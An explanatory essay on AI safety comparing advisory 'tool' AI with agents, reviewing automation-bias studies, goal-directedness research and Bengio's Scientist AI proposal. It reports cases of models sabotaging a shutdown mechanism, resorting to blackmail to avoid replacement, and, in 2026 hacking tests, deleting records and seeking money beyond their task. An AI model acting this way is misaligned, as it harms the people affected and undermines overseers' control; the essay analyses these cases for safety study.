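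The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs are adequate, so the evidence for the new isolation comes from the company itself. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate and lighter review that METR carried out in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August.

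## AI that only gives advice

The models that escaped their sandboxes in 2026 could run programs and send data across a network. Developers can instead build an AI without such abilities. A tool AI reports its conclusions and leaves all action to people, whereas an agent chooses and carries out actions itself.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for AI tools in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group now called MIRI, which wanted to build a powerful agent with carefully designed goals. The web page *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique.

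### A report instead of an action

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores them by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another. Tricking the driver would not help the program achieve anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it.

He thought a far more capable AI could work in the same way, with a program of two steps:

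1. Calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity P, given the available data.
2. Report that action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives.

An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out the action.

The proposal works only if the two steps can be separated. If programmers can write the calculation as separate code, they can follow it with code that reports the result and never write instructions for acting. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software allowed this separation. He also guessed, without much confidence, that any intelligent program has to list and score possible actions before it takes one.

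Karnofsky distinguished a tool from a sealed oracle, which he understood as an AI with its own goals that people were trying to confine. A tool would have no goals, so it would not need to be confined. A later proposal, Scientist AI, aims for something similar by training a predictor to have no stake in outcomes.

His main conclusion was that a general-purpose AI in tool form would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent. He went further on deception, where he thought users would have no reason to fear that a tool was misleading them on purpose. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes and then argues against a stronger version of the idea, in which an AI that can't take actions can't do anything that people haven't approved. This is an elimination claim, and it assumes that the AI can do harm only by acting itself, that people really check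 its advice, and that nobody later gives it the power to act.

### What a summary can omit

Like an oracle, a tool can do harm through the people who act on its answers. A doctor who reviews a program's advice can protect the patient from a bad recommendation only if the doctor can tell that it is bad.

Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that reporting is much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. An AI might report that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, and scientists might be unable to work out whether the protein would fold as predicted. They could at least make the protein and test it, but they could not run a trial of a plan to reorganise a country's economy.

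Designers could require the AI to produce plans that people understand, but they would then have to define a good explanation. Stuart Armstrong concluded in *Tools versus agents* that this definition was nearly the whole problem. The best plan of a very intelligent AI would probably be a long series of steps, such as funding one laboratory and emailing one politician, whose overall effect nobody could judge by reading them. People would have to choose between plans from the AI's summaries. If the designers forgot something people care about, the summaries could leave it out.

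Suppose a hospital asks a tool AI how to shorten waiting times, and the best plan by that measure sends patients home a day early. The summary includes the new waiting time, the cost and the number of staff, because the tool's designers specified those items. It leaves out the increase in patients who will come back as emergencies. Every number in the summary is correct, but the managers approve a plan they would have rejected if they had known about that increase.

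Armstrong also feared that a tool would favour seductive plans. A plan that begins with an obvious murder will fail because people will abandon it early, so an AI searching for plans that succeed will tend to find ones that people don't want to stop, or can't. This is most worrying if the AI scores a plan by what happens after people read about it. Karnofsky's program scores each action as if somebody had already decided to take it, so a persuasive description would not raise the score. But developers train today's chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards an answer for how readers react to it.

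Even if nothing in the program favours persuasion, its summary for the hospital can omit the drawback that matters. Showing that a tool has no motive to deceive would therefore not prove that its advice is safe to follow.

### Whether people check

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on what people do with bad advice. Each person answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always reply "I don't know". Some could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that this AI almost always got wrong, so following its advice was usually a mistake.

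In the first experiment, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 6 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for people without it. In a later experiment, people with the AI were right less often (10 percent of the time, versus 28 percent without it) but rated their confidence higher (76 on average, versus 30).

The researchers then paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. Accuracy with the AI rose to 17 percent, perhaps because people asked for its advice less often, but they still almost never declined to answer. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was about as large.

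The participants answering film trivia had little except their memories to check the advice against. Doctors have more, but a randomised trial in Pakistan suggests that this isn't enough to protect them from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each of them diagnosed six written cases and could choose to see ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

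The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions given to half the doctors. These doctors averaged 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those who received unaltered suggestions. Because the first group still had sound advice in three cases, the errors probably lowered scores in the other three by more than 12 percentage points.

Better advice could make the remaining errors harder to catch. As Gwern points out, the more people use and trust a tool AI, the less they will check an answer before acting on it.

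### The pressure to remove the reviewer

Checking also takes time. Suppose an AI needs one minute to propose a change to a program and an engineer needs nine minutes to review it. An AI that worked instantly would cut the total from ten minutes to nine, whereas removing the engineer would cut it to one. As the AI gets faster, the engineer's review makes up a larger share of the total time.

The core of Gwern's economic argument is that people want results more than advice. They want to be at their destination more than they want good directions from Google Maps, and a self-driving car gets them closer to that. In chess tournaments that let people and computers play as a team, the human partner helped at first, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Gwern accepts that law or fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption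 of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

Much ordinary software already acted without first getting its users' permission, though people tend to notice only the programs that consult them. Yudkowsky observed that a car applies stability control without first getting the driver's permission, and that a computer reallocates memory in the same way.

Karnofsky anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore research on how to make agents safe, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That is a reasonable answer to the Singularity Institute, but it means an AI will stay a tool only if somebody enforces the restriction.

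Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. An image classifier that can request the photos it is least sure about learns more from each one than a classifier given random photos. The Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only report, so with enough experience to learn when that is best, it should perform at least as well as a tool.

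This is a weaker reason to expect tools to disappear. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and a classifier that selects its own photos doesn't need control of anything else. A developer could train a system in these ways and still sell it only as an adviser.

Karnofsky himself became less confident in tools. In 2016, he wrote in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, might make agents much easier to build than tools. He had expected users of a tool to be able to see how it reached its conclusions, but he now thought the new methods made this extremely hard. He still saw some potential in tools, but a greater risk than before that they would prove infeasible.

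### A dosing adviser in three arrangements

Suppose a hospital buys a program that recommends drug doses for intensive care patients. According to its safety case, the program can't give anyone a dangerous dose, because it only advises and a doctor decides. It makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and 50 of them are dangerous.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gives an idea of how many dangerous recommendations a doctor would catch. It put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a screen of recommendations that appeared to come from an AI but that the researchers had written. Each doctor saw six patients, and for two of them the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

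The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the dangerous doses, or 92 percent if requests for a senior opinion count as stops. They said they would also stop 29 percent of the safe ones.

At the 83 percent rate, doctors who check every recommendation would miss 8 or 9 of the hospital's 50 dangerous doses. They would also stop about 2,900 safe doses, or 70 for every dangerous one they caught. After a year, the managers might reasonably want less checking. They could let nurses enter the doses as displayed, with a doctor checking one in ten before it is entered. Later they might connect the program to the pumps and have a doctor review one dose in ten after it is given.

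| Arrangement | Who or what sets the dose | Dangerous doses given each year |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | A doctor, every time | 8 or 9 |
| Sampled review | A nurse, with a doctor checking one in ten first | About 46 |
| Connected pump | The program, with a doctor reviewing one in ten later | 50 |

The original claim no longer holds when doctors review only a sample of doses. The program still only displays a number, but no doctor makes a decision about nine doses in ten. An inspector who looked for a connection between the program and the pumps would find nothing wrong until the third arrangement, although the second introduced most of the added danger. Retesting the model wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model hasn't changed.

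The real numbers could be better, since nurses would catch some of the more extreme doses. They could also be worse, because the dangerous doses in the experiment were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and one recommendation in three was dangerous. A doctor who sees only one dangerous recommendation in 200 will probably be less alert.

Karnofsky had recommended a similar progression for how a tool AI collects data. Programmers would begin by reviewing all of the AI's proposals, then drop individual checks after experience showed that the process worked. This may be sensible, but a safety case that relied on a check has to change when programmers drop that check.

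### How chatbots became agents

The chatbots of the early 2020s were close to being tools, since they mostly wrote text and left any action to their users. But they lacked the transparency of the programs Karnofsky had in mind, which would show users a list of actions and scores.

A developer can easily turn such a chatbot into an agent. The developer tells the model that text in a certain format will count as a command, then connects it to software that runs the commands and returns the results. The model still produces text. Karnofsky's separable steps make this conversion easier, because a programmer who can replace "carry out the action" with "report the action" can also do the reverse.

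Confusingly, developers call the functions that a model can use in this way "tools", so giving a model tools makes it an agent. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 of these functions, which developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some only read or analysed data, while others took actions such as editing files, sending emails or transferring money. The second group's share of use rose from 27 to 65 percent over those 16 months.

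Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether anyone ran the software. Software development accounted for about 90 percent of the downloads, so the figures are little evidence of use in hospitals. Most of the action functions were for work with medium stakes, such as editing files, but some could make financial trades.

The companies that build the models don't control all of these connections. In December 2024, somebody published an unofficial link between AI agents and Google Calendar. Anthropic added its own to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. If a developer promises that a model only gives advice, customers may therefore be able to break that promise.

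Many programmers now work with agents every week. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

People have also changed how they review an agent's work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Supervising an agent this way may work well for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version, but an interruption comes too late for a payment that has already gone through.

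*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) credits Karnofsky with making a fairly concrete prediction. He was right that very capable AI could begin as something that only answered questions, but people did not leave it that way, as Gwern predicted.

### Keeping AI as a tool by choice

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services. Each would do a bounded task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Its maker could test it on that task, and it would not need long-term plans. Drexler also expected narrow tools to outcompete agents economically, despite the advantages Gwern sees in agents.

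Drexler did not think this made agents irrelevant. "My intention is not to disregard agent-focused concerns," Drexler wrote in a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. One such concern is that narrow services can form an agent when somebody connects them. The dosing adviser only calculates a dose and a pump controller only delivers the dose it receives, but together they can drug a patient without anyone deciding to. A safety review therefore has to cover the connections as well as the services.

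Others believe on principle that AI should remain a tool. Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that people should set the goals and stay firmly in control, and that how we describe AI influences how we design and regulate it. Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who want developers to build intelligent tools rather than substitutes for human agency, but also warns against depending too much on the tools.

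A hospital could limit an AI to giving advice by forbidding any connection between it and the drug pumps, and by requiring a doctor to decide on every dose. Regulators could help enforce these rules. Stein's method of tracking published functions was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who wanted to monitor agents that can make transactions. The method would not show whether a doctor had read a recommendation before accepting it, so the hospital would also need to test its doctors by occasionally planting an error in a recommendation.

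Good evidence supports Karnofsky's main claim, that a tool is safer than an agent. Even Armstrong, who thought the difference was slight, accepted that people could abandon a plan if its first steps looked wrong. Most of the doctors in the simulated ward stopped the dangerous doses, whereas a program connected to every pump in a hospital could repeat an error many times before anyone noticed.

These are reasons to choose the adviser over the connected pump, but they don't show that an adviser has no such hazard. Even with full review, the hospital in the example can expect to give 8 or 9 dangerous doses a year. It still needs pumps that block any dose above a fixed limit and staff who know how to treat an overdose.

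## Claims that language models have no goals

Once a hospital connects a model to its pumps, nobody can argue that the model is safe because it only gives advice. But one can still argue that even if the model can act, it has no reason to act against people because it doesn't want anything.

In a 2023 essay, the technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote, "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). His reason was that AI is not alive. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), summarising the essay, added that an AI is no more likely to decide to kill someone than a toaster is to decide to burn the house down.

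Others base the argument on evolution. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems did not evolve this way, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". *The Selfish Machine* describes the optimists' view that people might have reason to fear intelligent aliens, which would have evolved, but not machines they built themselves.

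Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) offers a third version, describing chatbots as improvisers that produce plausible strings of words. On this view, if a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it does so because people in similar stories write such things.

### Three readings of "no goals"

In its most modest form, the claim is that nobody gave the model an objective about the world. Developers first train a language model to predict text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability p to the word that comes next, and training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty −ln p. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is about 0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The penalty does not depend on what happens to Paris or to anyone who reads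 the sentence.

The claim that language models have no goals is true of the first stage of training, but it reveals little about how the finished model behaves. A model that accurately predicts a chess champion's moves will produce moves that tend to win. Developers also follow the first stage with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers.

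A second reading is that the model has no stable preferences, meaning it doesn't favour the same outcomes from one conversation to the next. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster. The performance doesn't reveal what the actor wants or how they will behave after the show.

The third reading is that the model doesn't behave in a goal-directed way, meaning that it doesn't choose actions for their results. This claim is much harder to defend. A chess program is goal-directed in this sense, although few people think it cares about winning.

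### The missing premise

However one reads "no goals", the argument for safety needs a second premise, which Andreessen did not state:

1. Language models have no goals of their own.
2. An AI can do serious harm only if it has a goal of its own.
3. So language models can't do serious harm.

Toasters are a counterexample to the second premise, because they have no goals but still cause house fires, which is partly why people fit smoke alarms. The software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket also had no goals.

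Zador and LeCun list weapons and failures in life-critical systems among the real risks of AI, and conclude only that an AI is unlikely to seize power of its own accord. They deny that an AI has an animal's drives but accept that it can have goals, writing that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) discusses the fictional computer that kills astronauts to avoid disconnection. A summary of the argument in Human Progress describes the goals of properly designed AI as "conditional and externally controlled". By that description, such an AI does have goals, and the remaining question is how well people control them.

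### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities to achieve a given goal. They score it like this:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different readings each time. Suppose towers built from random pairs average 15 centimetres, and the model could average 17 by making full use of its measuring skills. If its towers average 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres, so it scores 0.75. A model with poor measuring skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

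The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025. Several scored as fully goal-directed when they only had to work out how to divide blocks into two equal towers. Most fell short when they had to gather information first. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but started building without doing so.

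These results contradict the third reading, but they also count against the view that AI pursues goals relentlessly. They cover only goals the researchers wrote into the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a model that stopped measuring early might have been following another tendency from its training, such as finishing quickly.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate simple mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still collected the useless key in 17 percent of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

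The researchers then trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were blurry but showed roughly where the model and its goal were. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one, so many moves that looked like failures to pursue the goal were sensible given an inaccurate map. The study covered only one model in a toy world, and changing the model's internal activity did not reliably change its moves. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model merely produces words that sound like a plan.

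### Models that interfered with a shutdown

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, thinks a survival instinct doesn't have to evolve. He told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals "will realize that it needs to survive" to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that intelligence doesn't have to work that way, since a person who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't start gathering the world's resources to make sure nobody can interfere.

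Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, created a small conflict of this kind. They gave models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could finish, sometimes even when the researchers had told it beforehand to allow the shutdown.

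Summerfield and colleagues object that such a model has received two conflicting instructions, and that wavering between them is not necessarily a sign of self-preservation. They suggest testing the same conflict with an innocuous story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavered there too, nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

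A team at Google DeepMind tested the explanation more directly by varying the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each version 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, so a run in which it saved its answers first counted as non-compliant.

| What the researchers told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
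| A shutdown might come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

If Gemini had a strong survival drive, the threat of being wiped should have made a difference. When the model failed to comply, its written reasoning was about completing the problems or saving its progress, and often about whether getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. The evidence points to confusion about priorities. o3 also complied every time under the clearer instructions.

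However, interfering with a shutdown to finish a maths test is goal-directed behavior, and is what Hinton's argument predicts. The goal came from the user, but it still gave the model a reason to remain switched on. Palisade's own clearer instructions reduced the interference but didn't eliminate it, so a user can't assume that any sensible wording will work. DeepMind's instructions also covered only the shutdown, so a model might still protect its task in some other way that nobody had thought to forbid.

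### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known experiment of this type is the agentic misalignment study, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. A model working for a fictional company had access to emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that an employee involved in the replacement was having an affair, which it could threaten to expose. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme version, models could kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

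In some versions, the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, so it might have resorted to blackmail only to protect that goal. The researchers also tried a version in which the model had no explicit goal and its replacement would share its priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the description of the new model or reasoned that losing them would hurt the company. The researchers suspected that a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup all contributed.

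This is harder to explain as the pursuit of an assigned task than the shutdown results are. It is some evidence that the models prefer to keep running, but it doesn't establish that the preference is stable. They might have behaved differently in a story with less pressure.

### Contrived scenes and assigned roles

Summerfield and colleagues note that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways of achieving the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The scenario therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little information about how often they would in a real office.

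Their criticism helps correct how people retell these experiments. In one, researchers suggested a hiring site to GPT-4 and operated it on the model's behalf. The popular version is that GPT-4 devised a plan to hire a human worker and lied about being blind to get past a website's test for robots. Hinton has described a chatbot copying itself to another server as evidence that it didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine traced the story to transcripts of a test in which researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs because "nothing else matters".

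A contrived test can't show how often something happens, but it can disprove a claim that it never does. Users also give agents demanding goals in ordinary work, and a manager could easily write "at all costs" in a prompt. The Quanta essay concludes that there is no reason to fear that AIs will develop a will to live and trick people to avoid shutdown, "Unless, of course, we tell them to." That exception covers a lot of what people could ask an agent to do.

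Saying that a model is only playing a role doesn't rule out harm either. The Next Web (2026) argues that blackmail does the same harm when the AI is playing an evil AI. A model connected to a real email account sends real emails, whatever role it is playing. Mitchell doubts that models have a survival instinct, but she thinks giving them access to things like bank accounts could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

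If models do play roles, developers can try to train them to play better ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returns to the blackmail scenarios, which it describes as fictional ethical dilemmas. Anthropic trained its models on stories it had written about AI characters who behave well in similar situations and explain their reasons. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests.

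That is a real improvement on a known problem, but it doesn't show that the models now behave well in every role. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in advanced models from across the industry, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Errors that serve no goal

Hägele and colleagues provide the best support for the second reading, that models lack stable preferences. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

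error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose answers scatter evenly around the right answer scores 1. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would tend to have a low score.

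The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety problems. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones.

The researchers don't conclude from these results that AI is safe, though Andreessen might welcome the findings. They expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable behavior. Averaging several answers reduces their variance in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten cuts it to a tenth. But averaging doesn't help with an action such as deleting a company's records, because the first attempt may already have deleted them.

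The study also doesn't rule out consistent errors. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had not rewarded the wrong thing in those tasks. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would become the main source of error as models improve. A rise in variance's share of total error also doesn't show whether consistent errors are becoming more or less common, because total error can change too.

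### Harm in pursuit of an assigned task

The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests in 2026 are direct evidence that an AI can cause serious harm without having a goal of its own. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations, but the company found "no evidence" of "goals beyond the assigned task" and no attempt to evade oversight. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records while looking for the hidden text it had been asked to retrieve.

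Claude Mythos 5 also acquired subgoals that nobody had given it. To publish its malicious software package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Although Mitchell is right that a person fetching coffee doesn't try to gather the world's resources, this model tried to obtain money that didn't belong to it in order to finish a test. It didn't need a survival instinct or a lasting interest in money to do this.

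The model's goal was external, as Boudry's argument requires, but control over it was weak. Anthropic restarted the run at several points and inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone. The model stopped immediately 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time after it had taken three more steps.

These were exercises in breaking into computers, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. This is reason to expect fewer incidents elsewhere, but it has nothing to do with whether the model has goals of its own. An agent that books travel or cleans up a database can also do damage by pursuing its task too narrowly.

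### What a developer can claim

A developer who has tested a model well can say that there is no evidence it has long-term plans of its own. This gives the developer less reason to fear that the model is behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise, and more reason to concentrate on accidents and badly specified tasks.

The claim holds only for the model and situations that the developer examined. Anthropic looked for hidden motives by reading its models' reasoning, questioning the models, analysing their internal activity and rerunning parts of the incidents. It warns that models don't always write down everything that influences them, and that its tools for reading internal activity can be wrong. A developer would have to check again after further training, or before giving the model much longer assignments. The Scientist AI proposal has the different and more ambitious aim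 of designing a model that never acquires goals.

Even a correct finding that a model has no long-term plans doesn't justify removing a spending limit, a backup or an alarm. Those safeguards protect people from what the model does, whether or not it has such plans. Opus 4.7, for example, deleted real records with no plan beyond winning its exercise.

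## An AI predictor trained to have no stake in outcomes

A developer who can't show that a finished model has no goals could try to train one that never acquires any. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed such a design, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as "trustworthy and safe by design", because it would explain the world instead of acting on it. In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research group in Montreal, to build it. Philanthropists gave the group $40 million, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

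In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Each part comes in degrees, and Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. They want Scientist AI to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and hardly any goal-directedness.

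The safety argument can't rest only on limiting the actions available to Scientist AI, because, like Karnofsky's tool AI, it would still affect the world through people who act on its answers. LawZero also has to train it in a way that gives it no reason to choose answers for their effects.

### Records of who said what

Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, including lies, flattery and pleas for survival. LawZero would label the same text before training. "The Earth is flat" would become a record that a particular society said so in a particular year, which is true even though the Earth is round. LawZero would label only direct measurements, proofs and program output as facts.

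The AI is trained to estimate whether a claim is true as part of explaining why somebody made it. A user can then ask a question in the format reserved for facts and get the AI's estimate of what is true, instead of what a person would probably say.

The predictor is trained to estimate the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after updating on all the evidence. Suppose a new drug has a 20 percent chance of working, and its manufacturer announces that it works. Manufacturers say this about 95 percent of working drugs and 60 percent of useless ones, so the announcement raises the probability only to 28 percent. If an independent trial then comes out positive, which happens for 80 percent of working drugs and 10 percent of useless ones, the probability rises to 76 percent.

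No computer can do this exactly for every statement in a language, so LawZero plans to train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate it, using a score that is best only when every answer matches the posterior. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is. For example, the Predictor might give a drug a 60 percent chance of shrinking a tumour. It might also give the drug a 50 percent chance of reaching the tumour, an 80 percent chance of shrinking it if it does, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The last three figures imply a 45 percent chance of shrinking the tumour, not 60, and training would penalise the contradiction.

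*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published in June and revised in July, presents the formal safety argument. It specifies what the labelling has to achieve but doesn't provide a finished method. This matters because a false claim labelled as a fact would mislead the Predictor directly.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

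LawZero calls its main safeguard consequence-invariant training. Developers may score, update and select versions of the Predictor only by how well those versions fit a fixed set of data. They may not use what happened after somebody read an answer, or what they expect to happen. This rules out training on users' ratings, as well as most reinforcement learning.

The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because nobody scores it on whether the consequences were good. If researchers later observe what an answer led to, they can add that observation to the data for a new training run, as evidence about the world and not as a reward.

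The rule applies to people as well as code. Suppose a company has two versions of the Predictor that fit the data equally well, but one makes gloomier forecasts that lead customers to cancel their subscriptions. If the company keeps the other version for that reason, it has selected a predictor for its effects, and an inspector who read only the training program would not notice.

The software surrounding the Predictor, called the scaffold, uses the Predictor as a guardrail before releasing an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it will. It also estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this answer would cause a harm the designers have specified, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

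### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank's depositors stay calm if a trusted AI announces less than a 30 percent chance of a bank run, but rush to withdraw their money if it announces more. The real chance of a run is 10 percent after a low forecast and 90 percent after a high one. A forecast of 50 percent would be wrong, because announcing it would make the chance 90 percent. Forecasts of 10 percent and 90 percent would each be accurate once announced, so accuracy doesn't determine which of the two the AI announces.

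Rewarding accuracy after release could make matters worse. Suppose a run would be 10 percent likely after a forecast of 10 percent, and 99 percent likely after a forecast of 99 percent. The expected squared error would be 0.09 for the first forecast and about 0.01 for the second. A predictor rewarded for small errors would learn to cause the run, because a near-certain outcome is easier to predict. In April 2026, Bengio told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that earlier plans for oracles had this flaw because their designers assumed they would have to reward an oracle for good predictions in the future, which gives it a reason to make the world simpler.

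In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI to predict as if it did not exist or could not affect anything. This produces a single answer, but releasing that answer can make it false. For example, if a bank run had a 35 percent chance of happening with no forecast announced, releasing that figure could start a panic and raise the chance to 90 percent. They also suggested a guardrail that would withhold forecasts with an unacceptable influence, for example on an election.

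The 2026 version has the Predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. The chance of a run would be 10 percent if the system announced 10 percent, and 90 percent if it announced 50 or 90 percent. Each question has one right answer, so the Predictor has no choice to make.

Instead, the scaffold chooses which forecast to announce. It looks for forecasts that match the probability predicted if they are announced, and finds two, 10 percent and 90 percent. It must then choose between them using an explicit rule that people have audited. If the rule is to prefer the forecast with less predicted harm, it announces 10 percent. If no forecast matches, it can announce the one that comes closest.

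This is a sensible solution, but the system as a whole still steers outcomes, because the scaffold prevents a bank run by selecting a forecast for its effects. A person wrote the scaffold's rule and others can read it, whereas a preference inside a neural network may be invisible. But the rule works only when the designers can agree which outcome is worse. In Bengio's example, voters believe whatever the AI forecasts about an election, so it could correctly name either candidate as the winner. A rule about harm may not favour either of them.

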